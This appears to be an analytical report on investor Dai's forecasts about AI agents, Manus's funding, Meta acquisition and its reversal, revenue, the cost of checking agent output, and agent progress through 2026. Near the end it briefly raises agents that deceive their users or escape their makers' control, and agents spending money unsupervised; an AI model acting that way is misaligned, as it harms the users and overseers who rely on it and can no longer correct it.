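Dai seems not to have commented publicly on Manus in the weeks around its launch. The host of What's Next recalled seeing him at Manus's first in-person event in North America, but gave no date. Dai answered the critics in an interview in about May 2026, when he already knew that Manus had found paying customers. According to Yopedia's summary, he said that people had at first dismissed products like Manus as "shells", the Chinese equivalent of wrappers, and now considered them critical. In support, he made the comparison described earlier, in which the harness is the operating system and the model is a replaceable processor, like an Intel or AMD chip.

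This is a good reply to the complaint that Manus had no technology of its own. Microsoft didn't make the processors that Windows ran on, but Windows was still Microsoft's own technology. The substitution Dai describes also happens in practice. The agents near the top of Steel.dev's GAIA leaderboard in 2026 scored around 89%, and several of them combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Manus moved in this direction too with Manus Flex, a version that lets customers connect their own model account, according to Future AGI's *Manus AI Benchmark Results, Pricing and Best Alternatives in 2026*.

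The same leaderboard also shows a weakness in the comparison. Its top entries came from Lenovo, China Mobile and an independent developer, among others, so building a harness that scores well on GAIA had become fairly common. Windows was hard to displace because thousands of other companies had written programs that ran only on it. Dai relies instead on users' reluctance to abandon a harness they have set up. That may hold for a programmer who has spent weeks adjusting a coding agent, but someone who asks Manus for a market study twice a month has much less to lose by trying ChatGPT.

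The comparison is even weaker as an answer to the fear that model makers would absorb Manus, because the model makers, its processor companies, also sell agents, its operating systems. Dai noted that OpenAI's Codex had started a price war with Anthropic's Claude Code by offering similar abilities for about half the price. A start-up that buys its models from either company would struggle to match such price cuts. Being able to switch suppliers protects Manus if one of them raises its prices or cuts it off, but not if a supplier sells a cheaper agent directly to Manus's customers.

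A better model can take over some of the harness's work, whereas a faster chip still needs an operating system to manage files and memory. OpenAI trained Deep Research by reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks, and the model learned to plan a search and backtrack when it failed. Developers had often tried to achieve this with software around the model. Dai's advice to build general products relies on this kind of progress, but it also leaves a company like Butterfly Effect with less to sell, because each new model can do more of the job by itself.

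## What became of Manus and of Dai's forecast, April 2025 to December 2026

In April 2025, a month after the launch of Manus, the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect at a valuation of about $500 million. ZhenFund also invested. New US rules required American investors to notify the Treasury of investments in Chinese AI, and by May the Treasury was reviewing the deal. Benchmark's lawyers had concluded that the rules did not apply, partly because Manus was a wrapper around other companies' foundation models and did not train its own. That summer the company moved its headquarters to Singapore, taking about 40 of its roughly 120 employees in China and laying off the rest. It also blocked users in mainland China. Its annualised revenue was about $90 million in August and $125 million in December, though some reports give $100 million for December.

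At the end of December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began an investigation in January, and the authorities barred Manus executives from leaving the country. On 27 April 2026, China ordered the deal undone. According to 凤凰网, the order came from the office that reviews foreign investments for security at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency. By the time the two companies began to separate, Meta had reportedly absorbed Manus's staff and technology, and ZhenFund and other investors had received their money (ChinaTechNews.com, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). In June, reports emerged that the early Chinese investors planned to buy their shares back from Meta at the original price.

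Manus announced its return to independence on 11 August and completed it on 1 September. In October, Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round of more than $500 million that ZhenFund joined. 钛媒体's *Manus重新独立，Agent之战换了打法* puts the expected valuation at about $4 billion, including the new money, and calls it double what Meta paid. Excluding the new money, that valuation puts the existing business at about $3.5 billion, which is closer to 75% more than Meta paid. If the buy-back went ahead as planned, ZhenFund gave up a cash profit and got back shares that were worth more on paper but much harder to sell.

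### What the revenue and the sale price show

Annualised revenue is easy to inflate. Suppose a customer pays $228 in January for a year's subscription at $19 a month. The company has earned only $19 by the end of January, or $228 annualised. If it counts the whole payment as January's revenue and multiplies by 12, it gets $2,736. Ji Yichao warned against counting prepayments this way in August 2025, as zhangxinyue reported, and Xiao Hong said it would have raised Manus's figure from $90 million to more than $120 million. Their care to avoid this mistake makes the $90 million figure more believable.

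The revenue is good evidence that agents had become a product people would pay for, which is the most modest reading of Dai's forecast. It is much weaker evidence that the agents did their jobs well. Dai told What's Next that Manus charged a fixed fee plus an amount for usage, and that most of its revenue came from usage. A customer who has to run a task twice may therefore pay twice. Dai said the company had argued internally about usage pricing, which protects its profit margin but discourages people from using the product freely. It had no clear answer, partly because the two approaches were hard to test side by side.

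AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) cites a report by The Information that annualised revenue had reached about $500 million by June 2026. That is four times December's $125 million, but Meta owned Manus for most of that time and had said it would build Manus's technology into its own products. It isn't clear how much of the growth Manus would have achieved independently, or how much of it remained after the separation.

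Meta paid $2 billion, roughly 16 times annualised revenue, for a working agent, its customers and the team that had built it. That could have been a good purchase even if every Manus user checked every result. The investors of October 2026 paid about eight times annualised revenue, if the June figure still held. They may have paid a lower multiple because they worried about politics, or about the larger companies, including Meta, that were by then selling similar agents.

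### A decade of agents

Dai recorded his episode of What's Next at about the time of the Meta sale. He said the rise of agents had not much surprised him. He also recalled that around the start of 2025, when other investors were asking whether bigger training runs still brought worthwhile gains and whether spending on data centres would fall, he was firmly optimistic about the stock market because he saw opportunities in coding and agents. This is still a recollection, but it gives some support to the idea that he expected agents before Manus came out.

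Dai was much less optimistic about how soon people could leave agents to work alone. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving software, had said that agents would take a decade. Dai found this convincing because Karpathy had seen how slowly self-driving cars improved. This is consistent with calling 2025 the year of agents, since the Chinese phrase means the first year of an era, which is a less dramatic forecast than it sounds in English.

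Dai's comparison of assistants with level 2 cars, and of agents with level 3 cars, is mainly about responsibility. The engineers' scale defines whether the driver or the car must watch the road, and at level 3 the driver can look away until the car signals the driver to take over. Dai added that a system that takes over a job must also be able to take the blame when something goes wrong. An AI assistant that drafts a contract for a lawyer to correct is at level 2, while an agent that negotiates and signs the contract would be at level 3. Somebody would then have to decide who pays if the agent agrees to a ruinous clause.

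Ten years earlier, Dai said, a driverless car could already travel a dozen or so miles without trouble. The industry then spent a great deal of time and money on handling unusual situations, recovering from mistakes and being able to take responsibility for accidents. At the end of 2025, by his count, Waymo's driverless taxis still operated in fewer than ten cities, and Tesla's system still required drivers to watch the road. (Waymo's cars are beyond level 3 because they have no driver to take over.) He expected agents to meet similar difficulties. He thought some hallucinations were unavoidable because language models choose words by probability. The models also make mistakes that a supervisor would never think to look for. A model that can produce a good market study may rank 9.11 above 9.9, and after developers fix that error, another strange one turns up.

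His best example is a report that is 90% right, with perhaps another 5% wrong. The reader knows it contains errors but not where, so has to either send it out anyway or check all of it. Suppose the report makes 100 factual claims, five of them false, and each takes three minutes to check. Checking them all takes five hours. If a better model made only one mistake, finding it could still take five hours. Spot checks don't help much, because someone who checks 20 of the claims at random has about a 32% chance of missing all five errors. Agents also produce far more material than people do. Ten such reports would need 50 hours of checking, more than a normal working week.

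So the amount of checking stays high as agents improve, until the reader trusts the agent enough to stop or the agent can flag its own doubtful claims. If it flagged 15 claims and all five errors were among them, checking those 15 would take 45 minutes. An agent that flagged its likely errors could be more useful than one that made slightly fewer mistakes.

The host of What's Next objected that human assistants also book the wrong flights, and that people might forgive an agent for errors they would never accept from a car. Dai thought agents needed to be nearly as accurate as self-driving cars because bad decisions also cost money, but this seems too strict for most office work. A mistake in a first look at an industry does little harm if the investor reads further before buying anything. Dai himself used Manus this way. His standard fits jobs such as filing a company's tax return, where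 an error is expensive and may go unnoticed for years.

Dai also thought that better technology would not be enough. An employee who hands in a report written by an agent is still responsible for it, and Dai wondered whether companies would eventually change that rule. He saw this as a question of organisation and even culture, which is another reason to expect a long wait.

### The Year of R

Dai's outlook for 2026, which ZhenFund's podcast 此话当真 called "The Year of R", also combined long-term confidence with doubts about the near future. The first R, return, was the most urgent. AI companies had spent so much on chips and data centres that investors would expect customers and revenue. He called 2026 the first big year for handing in homework, and saw a risk that the industry would not have enough results to show.

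His doubts were mostly about consumers. The billion people easiest to win over were already using chatbots, and only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid, according to the figure used on What's Next. OpenAI could hardly press the others to pay while Google was competing for them with Gemini. Advertising would help, but advertisers spend a fairly stable share of their sales, so much of the revenue would have to be taken from Google and Meta. Real growth had to come from AI doing work that nobody could do before.

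He also did not expect companies that sell tokens to earn more simply because people used more of them. His rule of thumb was that a company can charge by the token for the best models available, but a year later has to offer the same ability for a flat fee. After another year, open models provide that ability almost free, and a year after that, it runs on the customer's own device. He compared tokens to internet bandwidth. People use far more than they did 20 years ago without paying proportionally more, and much of the profit went to companies that sold things over the network.

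The lack of idle AI chips reassured some investors but not Dai, because the internet bubble had burst in 2000 while telephone companies were still laying cable. Share prices follow expectations, and he thought anyone who waited for idle chips before selling might already have lost half their money. The host had heard that Dai had sold all his own shares. Dai still expected AI to be enormously valuable in the long run, and he thought a bubble could be useful if professional investors bore most of the losses and it left behind new inventions and infrastructure.

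The second R was research. Existing training methods still worked, but Dai thought they now brought gradual gains. He thought AI that could learn from a few examples and keep improving would need new ideas. Such learning matters for agents because developers would not need to anticipate every unusual case if an agent learned from its own mistakes. He thought large laboratories were too busy competing on test scores and revenue to give this research enough room, and that this was why well-known researchers were leaving to start their own laboratories.

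The third, "remember", meant products that remember their users. An agent that already knows how a client likes her reports needs fewer instructions, and she loses that benefit if she switches to another. In an interview around May 2026, Dai imagined his agent hiring a podcaster's agent to help prepare for an interview. About 1,000 yuan of a 10,000-yuan fee would cover tokens, and the other 9,000 would pay for what the podcaster's agent had learned. If he is right, memory could protect a company such as Butterfly Effect better than its software does, though OpenAI and Meta can also build agents that remember.

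### What Dai got wrong about coding

By the time of that interview, Dai had changed his mind about part of the first R. He had expected OpenAI's revenue to disappoint. Subscriptions had grown more slowly and advertising had made less progress than expected, but he admitted that he had badly underestimated how much companies would pay for coding agents. He credited improvements in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models, which could keep working through long programming jobs that earlier models could not finish. He bought shares in makers of memory chips, processors and other hardware in short supply, and described his approach as holding strong opinions weakly.

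It was surprising that he missed this, since he had been optimistic about coding agents a year earlier. His argument about checking helps explain why they sold so well. A programmer can run new code, and automatic tests can find many of its faults in seconds. An agent can use the same tests to correct its work before anyone sees it. There is no similar test for a market study. Dai had treated reliability as the same obstacle for all agents, but it was a much smaller one in programming, where errors are easiest to find. Even so, a program can pass every test and still do something its owner didn't want.

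Dai still had the same main worry. Coding agents had brought their sellers more revenue, but he saw no proof yet that the software the agents wrote made enough money for the buyers. A company with ten times as much programming capacity still has to decide what is worth building. He compared the problem to the electrification of factories. Steam-powered factories had arranged their machines around one central shaft, and electric motors let owners lay them out along a production line. Owners had to reorganise the factory to get the full benefit, and Dai thought companies might need a decade to reorganise for AI.

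Dai has said little about safety beyond reliability and responsibility. In the same interview he discussed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer and can read the files there. He recognised that this was a security risk and made large companies cautious, but he saw their caution mainly as an opportunity for start-ups, which could "move fast and break things". He also thought governments would have to deal with unemployment, through a basic income or redistributive taxes. He does not appear to have discussed agents that deceive their users or escape their makers' control. This is a noticeable gap because his test is whether a person can stop paying attention, and someone who has stopped watching an agent is badly placed to notice either problem.

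### Agents by late 2026

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a collection of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which METR published two weeks after Manus came out in March 2025, put the best result at about an hour, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In February 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 98 hours because few of the tasks were still hard enough to test the model properly. Even the bottom of that range is well above the little over three hours that METR's earlier trend, a doubling about every seven months, would have produced by then. By December 2026 the strongest agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled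 person a day or more.

This supports Dai's confidence that agents would improve quickly, and it makes a decade's wait look too long, at least for programming. It is weaker evidence against his doubts about unsupervised work, because an agent that fails half the time still needs somebody to check it. When METR required success on 80% of tasks, the length of task Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete fell from an hour to about 15 minutes. Even then, few people would sign a contract without reading it if the agent were right only 80% of the time. METR also needs tasks that it can score, mostly automatically, so its results come from work that is easiest to check.

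Large companies were also offering agents to consumers by then. Meta, having parted with Manus, had its own personal agent, Muse, by late September 2026. 智东西's *超33亿元！Manus拿下国内Agent创企最大单笔融资，腾讯投了* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had built agents into their main products, and argued that start-ups were under pressure from both these products and open-source agents. That makes agents a leading kind of AI product, though people who have an agent in an app may never use it.

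Manus responded to this competition on 28 September with a new version, which 智东西's *Manus 2.0突然发布！挑战Meta Muse* (2026) presented as a challenge to Muse. Users could previously schedule tasks for a set time. In the new version, an event such as a new email or a change in advertising results can start a task automatically. In one of the company's own test configurations, the new harness used 23.2% fewer tokens than the old one, finished 28.2% sooner and cost 32% less to run. These savings are useful to a company that pays for other companies' models, but the figures don't measure whether the results improved.

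The new version also gives each agent a computer, an email address, a phone number and a wallet, according to 字母AI's *Manus这次，直接冲着“人”去了* (2026). Nine months earlier, purchases had come up on What's Next as a reason for caution, because an agent may spend money on an order that nobody can cancel, and because people need more help deciding what to buy than placing the order. The wallet lets Manus's agents spend money themselves, which moves their abilities closer to level 3, but Dai's standard also requires somebody other than the user to answer for a bad purchase.
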